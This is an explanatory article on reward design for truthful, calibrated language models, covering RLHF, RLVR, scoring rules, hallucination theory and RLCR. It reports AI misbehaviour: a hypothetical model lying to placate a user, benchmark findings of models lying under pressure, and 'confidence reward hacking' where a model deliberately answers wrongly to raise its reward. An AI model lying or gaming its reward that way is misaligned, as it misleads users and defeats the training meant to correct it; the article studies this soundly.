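# Training language models to seek the truth and state calibrated confidence

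## Choosing what to reward and how to measure it

A large language model is a program that generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. People use these models to answer questions, write code and summarise evidence, but the text is equally fluent whether or not it is correct. Researchers call a plausible false statement presented as fact a hallucination. To reduce such errors, researchers working on truth-seeking and calibration look for training rewards that favour true answers and stated confidence that matches how often the answers are right. They draw on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. They also score language models' probabilities with a method that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasting in 1950.

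### Where a reward enters training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Lambert (2025) gives an example of the result in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Pretraining favours likely continuations, so it favours true sentences only to the extent that they are common in the text.

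Developers next fine-tune the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI's InstructGPT made the standard recipe in 2022. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the final stage. The reward is a learned estimate of what people prefer, and people who cannot check a claim may well prefer the answer that sounds better.

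Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker that gives the language model 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Lambert and his co-workers coined the name in 2024 for Tülu 3, an open model whose RLVR stage used only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek then scaled the method up to train R1, which reasons at length before answering. R1's reinforcement learning still took only 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, but reinforcement learning's share of compute has grown since. As of 2026, several laboratories train separate specialists with heavy reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one model.

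A common algorithm for this stage is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model generates a group of answers, 64 in that paper. Each answer gets a reward r, and the algorithm converts it into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the group has eight answers and two match the answer key. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. A designer who wants to reward something besides correctness can change r and keep the rest of the method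 the same.

### Five things a reward might aim at

The harder problem is deciding what r should stand for. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from the Anthropic AI Safety Fellows program, distinguishes several candidates with an example. A model trained largely on church texts is asked, in 1543, whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. In the first version, the model concludes in its reasoning that he probably is, but notes that the user is a clergyman who will be angry and dishonestly answers "false". In the second, it reasons that the idea must be false because it contradicts the Pope, and answers accordingly, which is honest but deferential. In the third, it treats astronomical observations as better evidence than the Pope, finds that Copernicus's theory fits past data better, and answers that the theory may be true, depending on how well it predicts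 future observations. The post reserves the term "truth-seeking" for the third case, where the model uses reasoning to challenge beliefs it absorbed from its training data.

Factuality is the agreement of a model's claims with reliable sources, while truthfulness is agreement with the facts, even where the sources are wrong. In 1543, a checker relying on the approved authorities would have accepted "false" as the correct answer to whether the Earth orbits the Sun. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the thing asked about, and honest if it gives the value the model believes most probable. A model that answered "false" because it believed the authorities would be untruthful but honest, whereas one that gave the same answer while believing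 that the Earth orbits the Sun would be neither.

Calibration is a property of many answers together, so a single reply about Copernicus can't show it. If the deferential model states 95% confidence in the church's position on a thousand questions, and the church is right on 950 of them, the model is perfectly calibrated even though Copernicus is one of its fifty errors. Its calibration score can't improve, so rewarding calibration wouldn't push it to examine the astronomy. Truth-seeking is the hardest of the five to quantify. *Martingale Score* (2025) describes it as weighing evidence and discovering new findings, and cautions that it may not be a single metric one can optimise.

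In real models, too, greater accuracy does not always come with greater honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) has 1,500 test cases, each with a prompt that pressures the model to assert something false and neutral questions about the same fact. It treats the model's consistent answer to the neutral questions as its belief, and counts a lie when the answer under pressure contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The exact figures deserve some caution, since the automated scoring agreed with hand labels on 86.4% of 150 validation cases, and the models date from early 2025 or before. However, the gap between the two correlations is too wide for labelling errors to explain. We therefore cannot assume that rewarding correct answers will also make a model more honest.

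### Scoring confidence

Suppose a model writes out, with each answer, a probability q that the answer is correct. We call q the model's stated confidence. Let a be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Three measures are common in this literature.

The Brier score is the average of (q − a)² over all answers, where q is the model's stated confidence and a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better. If an answer has a true chance p of being correct, its expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, so the model gets the best expected score by stating q = p. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and the property makes it a candidate for a reward.

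Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses ten groups.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Across all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, it is the share in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

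Here are two models that each answer ten questions and get seven right:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence and results | 70% on ten answers, 7 right | 90% on five answers, 5 right; 50% on five answers, 2 right |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Model A's confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. It gives every answer the same confidence, so every pair of a correct and a wrong answer is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5, the chance level. Model B is off by ten points in both groups, with 100% accuracy at 90% confidence and 40% accuracy at 50% confidence. Its Brier score is still lower, at (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.13. Of its 21 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct one has higher confidence in 15 and ties in 6. Ties count as half,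 so its AUROC is 18/21, or about 0.86.

Splitting the Brier score into parts shows where B gains. Both models start from 0.21, the score for stating the average accuracy every time. B's miscalibration adds 0.01, and its sorting of the questions into an easy half and a hard half subtracts 0.09. Someone who acts only on answers above 80% confidence gets five correct answers from B and no answers from A. Someone who lowers the threshold to 70% to use A's answers gets seven correct answers and three errors, and can't tell from A's confidence which ones are wrong.

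So B is less well calibrated but more useful, which means calibration alone is too weak a target. A model can reach an ECE of zero by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. ECE is also noisy on small samples. If a model's 90% answers are right 90% of the time, it will get five out of five such answers right 59% of the time, and its measured ECE will then be ten points.

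Confidence scores can also rank answers fairly well but be far from how often those answers are correct. Damani and colleagues found this when they tested one confidence measure on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its AUROC was 0.72 and its ECE was 0.36. This fault is easier to fix, at least on familiar questions, because a developer can rescale the scores against a sample of checked answers without changing their order. Rescaling can't help model A because its scores don't rank its answers.

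### Three places to read a model's confidence

Those HotpotQA figures came from averaging the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer, not from its stated confidence. A language model computes a probability for every token it might write next, so this measure takes almost no extra computation for anyone with access to those probabilities. But it can overstate confidence in models that reason before answering. By the time the model writes "Canberra" in the answer field, its reasoning has usually settled on Canberra, so the token is close to certain even if the earlier reasoning was uncertain. Damani and colleagues give this as the reason for the inflated confidence. Token probabilities also depend on wording, since "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" split the probability of one answer.

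Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids the problem of early commitment. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia twenty times and answers Canberra fourteen times and Sydney six times, its confidence in Canberra is taken to be 70%. This requires twenty runs instead of one, plus a way to decide when two replies give the same answer, which is easy for a city and hard for an essay. Agreement also measures only consistency, so the deferential model of 1543, which would reject Copernicus all twenty times, would be assigned 100% confidence in a wrong answer.

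The third way to read a model's confidence is to have the model state it, for example by writing "70%" beside its answer. Readers can use the number without access to the model's internals, and training can reward it directly because it is part of the output. However, nothing in next-token prediction ties the number to how often the model is right. The earlier studies that Damani and colleagues survey have mixed findings. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models overstate their confidence when asked for it, while Tian and colleagues (2023) found that in RLHF-trained models the stated numbers were better calibrated than the token probabilities. These findings suggest that stated confidence carries a usable signal that training has not yet shaped, which is why most methods for rewarding calibration work on it.

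### What can be checked

All of these measures need a record of whether the answer was correct, and someone or something has to supply it, so the choice of reward depends on what the designer can check.

Checking against an answer key takes the least work and is the hardest to dispute. Mathematics, trivia and exam questions have keys, but the score still depends on the matching rule. Damani and colleagues required an exact string match on HotpotQA, so correct answers worded differently scored zero. Without a key, a checker may be able to use a source, for example by comparing a biography with an encyclopedia claim by claim, but the encyclopedia's gaps and errors then affect the reward. A checker can score a forecast against the later event, and no source consulted when the forecast is made can contain the outcome. However, scoring has to wait for the event, and a single outcome is weak evidence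 of whether 70% was the right probability to state.

For many important questions, such as whether a research plan is sound or what a contested body of evidence supports, the only available measure is a judge's opinion. Friedl and colleagues point out that a training reward cannot depend directly on anything the developers do not observe. In their example, a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label in the training set happens to be right. A model then earns full reward whether it learns to predict if the code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two kinds of model give different answers only later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

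Friedl and colleagues prove two results about training a model on a judge's feedback. If the judge makes mistakes during training and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable model ends up imitating the judge. If the judge makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that imitates the judge. The second result doesn't establish how often this happens. It assumes that training favours no model over another that behaves equally well, but real procedures may favour some over others. It also covers only feedback on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues list methods that use feedback from a model's internal state as future work.

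## Why ordinary training rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argue that ordinary training encourages guessing. They prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every training document is true. They also argue that later stages of training fail to remove these errors because most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in April 2026.

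"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses Adam Kalai's birthday as its running example. DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, was asked for the date and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season.

### From writing statements to judging them

Pretraining trains a model to match the probabilities of text in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model (one that has only been pretrained) will make errors if it does this well but has limited data. Their argument links writing statements to the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by copying documents from an error-free training set, but it would then match the training distribution poorly.

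Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier on this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above 1/E, the statement counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that

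error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The term V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

The factor of 2 arises because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test. If the model gives an error a probability above 1/E, that error counts as valid. It makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with more than twice that probability. Now suppose the model gives some valid statements a probability of at most 1/E, so that they count as errors. If δ is small, the model gives statements below the threshold about the same total probability as the training text does. The valid statements there can account for at most 1/E each, so nearly all of the rest falls on errors.

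For example, if a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, one date is right, 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so all 365 dates are classified as errors, including the correct one, which makes up half of the test. The misclassification rate is therefore 0.5. Since V/E is 1/364 and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

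Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell valid spellings from invalid ones, and the bound allows it to make almost no spelling errors. Other patterns exist but are beyond what the model can represent. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", so it will be wrong at least half the time across the "she" and "he" versions of the sentence. Kalai and colleagues put letter counting in the same class. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, partly because it receives the word as chunks such as "EEP", whereas the reasoning model R1 spells the word out and counts reliably. A better model removes errors like these, but it can't supply a birthday that was missing from its training data.

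### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which no pattern in other data predicts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that depends on a simple count. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With N training examples, and E now standing for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

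error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof allows the model to memorise every birthday in its data, including those that appear only once. The errors come from birthdays it has never seen, and the singleton rate estimates how common those are. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the samples so far have turned up only once, the chance that the next sample is something new is about a fifth. The correction for sample size can be large, though. With a million examples, it takes 12 percentage points off the bound, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With 100 million examples, it takes off 1.5 points.

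The result covers any learning algorithm, but it rests on strong assumptions: the training text contains no errors, the examples are drawn independently, and users ask the same mix of questions that the training text contains. Each correct answer is also assumed to be random, independent of all the others, and limited to one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect false documents and varied wordings to push real error rates higher. But a model can often infer a rare fact from others, such as someone's native language from their place of birth. The answers are then not independent, and the singleton rate overstates the unavoidable errors for such facts.

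The theory also takes as given which statements are true. It grew out of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), in which Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the singleton bound. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a "fact" in that framework is whatever the document distribution contains. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The model trained on church texts in 1543 could deny that the Earth moves without hallucinating. A low hallucination rate by this definition is therefore not evidence that a model seeks the truth.

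Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier bound on small bigram models, which choose each item from the previous one alone. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, false statements rose from about 0 to about 50% of the output. This smaller rise is compatible with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

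### Two kinds of calibration

The 2023 paper does not rule out calibration as a remedy, though its title seems to. "Calibrated" means one thing in the claim that calibrated models must hallucinate and another when we train models to state calibrated confidence.

In the theorems, calibration describes the model as a predictor of text, whereas calibration of stated confidence concerns only the number the model writes beside its answer. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a nonzero δ leaves an easy way to lower the training loss. For some factor, multiplying the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by it and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1 would reduce the loss.

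A model that has never seen a person's birthday can still be calibrated, both in the probabilities it assigns and in the confidence it states. It gives every date a probability of 1/365, as a good text predictor should. If it then picks a date and states 0.3% confidence in it, the reader knows to ignore the date.

The model could also decline to give a date, but this makes it a less calibrated predictor of text. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays people ask about are new to the model, and that the training text always gives a date. A model that recalls the other 80% and writes "I don't know" for the rest makes no errors. It abstains on 20% of questions where the training text never does, so δ is 0.2. The bound becomes 0.2 − 0.2, or zero, which is consistent with the model making no errors. An assistant doesn't need to say "I don't know" as rarely as web text does, so this loss of calibration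 does little harm. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a program that answers what it can with a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

Making a model a worse predictor of text doesn't reliably reduce its errors, though. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned small models on 10,000 invented biographies and repeated some examples to disturb the models' calibration. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and only repetition at the start reduced it, by 8 to 10%. These models are old and small, and the two reviewers listed on the paper proved the theorem it tests.

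### Why later training keeps the guesses

The later stages of training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual way of grading answers discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the correct answer.

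RLVR uses these grades as its reward. Suppose the model samples eight responses to a question, of which one is a lucky guess, four are wrong guesses and three are abstentions. The GRPO formula gives the lucky guess an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven responses −0.38, so the update discourages the abstentions as much as the wrong guesses. If all five guesses are wrong, every advantage is zero and the update doesn't reinforce the abstentions.

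Kalai and colleagues also checked how common this grading was in mid-2025. They looked at ten benchmarks, made up of those on two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, plus SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten use right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors, so "I don't know" may score below a hallucination.

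Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. HELM's wider collection also has questions whose correct answer is "I don't know". But the ten include many of the tests that developers cite when presenting their models. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

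| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini above the newer model, although o4-mini makes nearly three times as many errors. The share of questions it attempted was 51 percentage points higher, but its accuracy was only two points higher. The models differ in many ways besides their willingness to abstain, so we can't tell from the table what caused the difference in their results.

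### What preference training adds

RLHF often has no answer key, so the argument about right-or-wrong grading doesn't directly apply to it. But older evidence suggests that RLHF also damages calibration. In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI measured the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training, using the probabilities the model assigned to options A to D. The ECE rose from 0.007, which is close to perfect, to 0.074.

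The summary of Vempala's talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes the loss of calibration to post-training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. The GPT-4 comparison doesn't establish this, because it shows only the overall change from post-training, on four-option multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of their quality. Training against such a reward model teaches the language model to state high confidence everywhere, because writing "95%" instead of "40%" raises the score without improving the answer. This bias affects stated confidence, whereas the GPT-4 measurement concerned token probabilities, so RLHF can harm both measures of confidence in different ways.

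Models' stated confidence was still poorly calibrated on hard questions in 2025. When Kalai and colleagues wrote, all reported accuracies on Humanity's Last Exam were below 30%, and most models had calibration errors above 70% because they stated high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. The exam probably overstates the problem, because its makers screened out questions that leading models could already answer. The results also don't include a comparison with the models' pretrained versions, so they can't show how much of the overconfidence came from post-training. Damani and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR and found that it can worsen calibration too.

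### How much the incentives explain

The step from tests to training is the weakest part of this account. A benchmark score doesn't change a model's weights, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but argues that accuracy-only scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. This is plausible, since a training method that teaches abstention will make a model look worse on most leaderboards. But the survey counts grading rules and doesn't measure their influence on developers. OpenAI's release of gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that developers can resist the pressure. The model had slightly lower SimpleQA accuracy than o4-mini and far fewer errors, and OpenAI released it while the leaderboards still graded on accuracy alone. The case that grading encourages guessing is stronger for RLVR, because there the grade is the training reward.

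Kalai and colleagues think that adding a few separate tests for hallucination would have little effect, because a model that admits uncertainty would still lose points on all the other tests. They want the main benchmarks to state a penalty for wrong answers instead.

Better models and search will not by themselves remove the incentive to guess. Search reduces the number of facts a model lacks, but right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when the search finds nothing. Some questions also have no answer that anyone could find. A model doesn't need to be large to recognise its limits. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to work out how likely its answer is to be right.

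Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. A biography with one wrong date counts as wrong, the same as a biography with ten wrong dates, and a partial answer such as "sometime in autumn" doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories.

Grading alone can't settle whether a model can tell what it knows from what it is making up. The proof that guessing raises expected scores takes the model's beliefs as given. If a model gave remembered and invented birthdays the same probability of being right, it would have no basis for answering one and abstaining on the other, however heavily a test penalised errors. GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training, which suggests that pretraining does provide a usable signal, at least for multiple-choice questions, and that later training weakened it.

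## Rewarding stated confidence

If a language model has some signal of which answers it is likely to get right, training can teach it to express that signal as a number. The most direct method is to ask the model for a probability with each answer and add a proper scoring rule to the reward. Damani and colleagues did this in RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

### From correctness to confidence

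An RLCR model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how sure it should be, and finally a confidence q between 0 and 1. With a again standing for 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

reward = a − (q − a)²

The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward, and the second is the Brier score of a single answer. The total reward is therefore 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, these rewards are 0.99 and −0.81. At 10% confidence, they are 0.19 and −0.01, so the penalty for a wrong guess is very small if the model labels it as a guess.

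Suppose the answer has probability p of being correct. The average of a is then p, and the average Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the first section. Subtracting one from the other gives

expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term contains q, and it is smallest when q = p. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability, which gives it an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the answer most likely to be correct also has the highest expected reward. If Canberra has a 70% chance of being right and Sydney has 20%, the expected reward is 0.49 for answering Canberra at 70% confidence and 0.04 for answering Sydney at 20%.

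This second property isn't obvious, because the Brier term alone favours answers that are certain to be wrong. "Paris", with 0% confidence, has a perfect Brier score of zero, whereas "Canberra" at 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Damani and colleagues prove that the correctness term outweighs this advantage, and that it also does so with other bounded proper scoring rules if the reward for correctness is large enough. The theorem describes the behaviour that maximises the reward, but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

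### How a heavier penalty pays for wrong answers

A designer who wants better calibration might double the Brier term. If the model's stated confidence q equals its probability p of being right, the expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or 2p² − p. This is 0.28 when p is 70%, zero at 50%, and −0.125 at 25%. A surely wrong answer given with zero confidence still earns zero. So whenever the model's best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right, the model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

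Any weight above 1 has this flaw. With a weight of k, giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying whenever p is below (k − 1)/k, which is one third for a weight of 1.5. RLCR uses a weight of 1, the largest that avoids this flaw.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and work out general conditions that prevent it. A model that states confidence q receives a reward of f(q) if its answer is correct and g(q) if it is wrong. The designer can choose both functions, but f must rise with q and g must fall. The expected reward must also be highest when q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, and this maximum must rise with p.

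The expected reward is p·f(q) + (1 − p)·g(q). For this to be highest at q = p, its slope there must be zero, so p·f′(p) must equal −(1 − p)·g′(p).

When confidence is calibrated, the expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), which never decreases as p increases. The last requirement is therefore met if a correct answer at the lowest confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer at that confidence. Under RLCR, both earn 0, so the reward passes. With the Brier term doubled, the correct answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails.

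The logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, gives ln(q) for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It fails the check even with 1 added for correctness, because ln(q) falls without limit as q approaches zero. The model then gets a higher expected reward by giving up whenever p is below about 65%. A designer can avoid this by giving the log score a small weight and setting a minimum confidence.

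Tan and colleagues tested several rewards on Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model. One of their datasets was a modified HotpotQA, in which they removed two source paragraphs at random from each question. The hard questions are those that lost the paragraphs needed to answer them. DeepMath and BigMath are collections of mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy after training:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
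|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier term doubled, accuracy on the modified HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the prediction that the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to answer correctly. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That reply is honest, but the user loses a guess that might have been right 40% of the time and could have been given with a stated confidence of 40%.

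On DeepMath, accuracy fell to near zero at every level of difficulty, but on BigMath and the ordinary HotpotQA it hardly changed. The theory shows when giving up would earn more reward than trying, but not whether the model will learn to give up during training, and Tan and colleagues leave that question open. The results may differ because the model succeeds less often on DeepMath. Even with the correctness-only reward, it solved only 53% of the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 95% of the easy BigMath ones. Early in training, giving up may therefore have earned more reward on most DeepMath problems, and the model may have learned to do it on all of them.

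### Choosing which way to err

All the rewards that strictly satisfy these conditions have their optimum at the true probability, but they penalize errors in confidence by different amounts. Under RLCR, stating a confidence 20 percentage points too high or too low lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. One of them, the Brier-log hybrid, gives a stated confidence q a reward of q if the answer is correct and q + ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. If the true probability is 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05.

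Other rewards in the range penalize overstating confidence less than understating it. The plain correctness reward is at the overconfident extreme because it doesn't penalize miscalibration at all. RLCR is in the middle, and the hybrid is at the underconfident end. A model that knew the exact probability p that its answer was correct would have no reason to state a different confidence under any of these rewards except plain correctness. Real models estimate p imperfectly, so we expect their errors to lean in the direction that is penalized less.

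When Tan and colleagues trained three small models, rewards nearer the overconfident end generally produced more overconfident models. The exception was one model on DeepMath, which often failed to write its answers in the required format. A designer could use this range of rewards to make a model more cautious where overconfidence does more harm.

A reward that passes the test against hacking can still reduce accuracy. On easy DeepMath problems, training with the hybrid reward gave 33% accuracy, compared with 53% for the correctness-only reward. On the other datasets, the hybrid reduced accuracy by no more than about three points. In theory, the hybrid gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly, so the drop in accuracy probably comes from difficulties in training.

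### What RLCR changed on familiar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering a question normally requires two particular paragraphs. The researchers left out neither, one or both of them, each in a third of the questions, so the model regularly saw questions it could not answer from the text. They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR from the same starting point, asking the RLVR model for its confidence only at test time. They also trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier to read the RLVR model's solutions and predict whether each was correct.

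| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RLVR with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

RLCR's accuracy was about one point lower than RLVR's, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for RLVR. The RLVR figures are what a model would get by always stating 100% confidence. Its Brier score and ECE would both equal its error rate of 37%, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

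Most of RLCR's gain comes from ending this blanket certainty. A model with RLCR's accuracy that stated 62% confidence for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.235, and RLCR improves on that only slightly, to 0.21. Its AUROC of 0.69 also indicates that its stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones only moderately well.

Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward, and a smaller part came from the written analysis of uncertainty that its prompt asks for. When Damani and colleagues gave the RLVR model the same instruction, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, which is still far better than RLVR. Skipping the analysis also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

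The RLCR model's confidence was also fairly coherent across repeated attempts. Since only one answer to a HotpotQA question is correct, the probabilities the model gives different answers should add up to no more than 1. On these familiar questions, the sums clustered around 1.

For mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained models on 15,000 Big-Math problems. RLCR matched RLVR's accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier had the same ECE but discriminated better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR caught up when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that RLCR alone doesn't readily teach a model to look for weaknesses in a proof or calculation, and that examples help.

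All these results come from the kinds of questions used in training. RLCR also improved calibration on other subjects, but its average ECE there was much higher, at 0.21 for the model trained on HotpotQA.

### Several answers, each with a probability

A user who sees a single confidence number knows how likely the answer is to be wrong, but not what the alternatives are. A doctor who reads "tuberculosis, 40%" would want to know what makes up the other 60%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to a model that reasons once, then writes three different answers with a confidence for each. In one example, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

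The reward is the number of correct answers minus the Brier term, which is the average of the three squared gaps between confidence and outcome. Averaging gives the Brier term a weight of only one third on each answer, well below the limit of 1, so the model has no incentive to fill the list with deliberate errors.

The researchers tested the method on DDXPlus, a dataset of patient descriptions in which several diagnoses can count as correct. They compared one list of three answers with three separate samples from a single-answer RLCR model. The list contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses and used 510 tokens, while the three samples contained 0.65 and used 1,378. However, the first diagnosis on the list was correct 43% of the time, against 55% for the single-answer model. This may be because the reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers.

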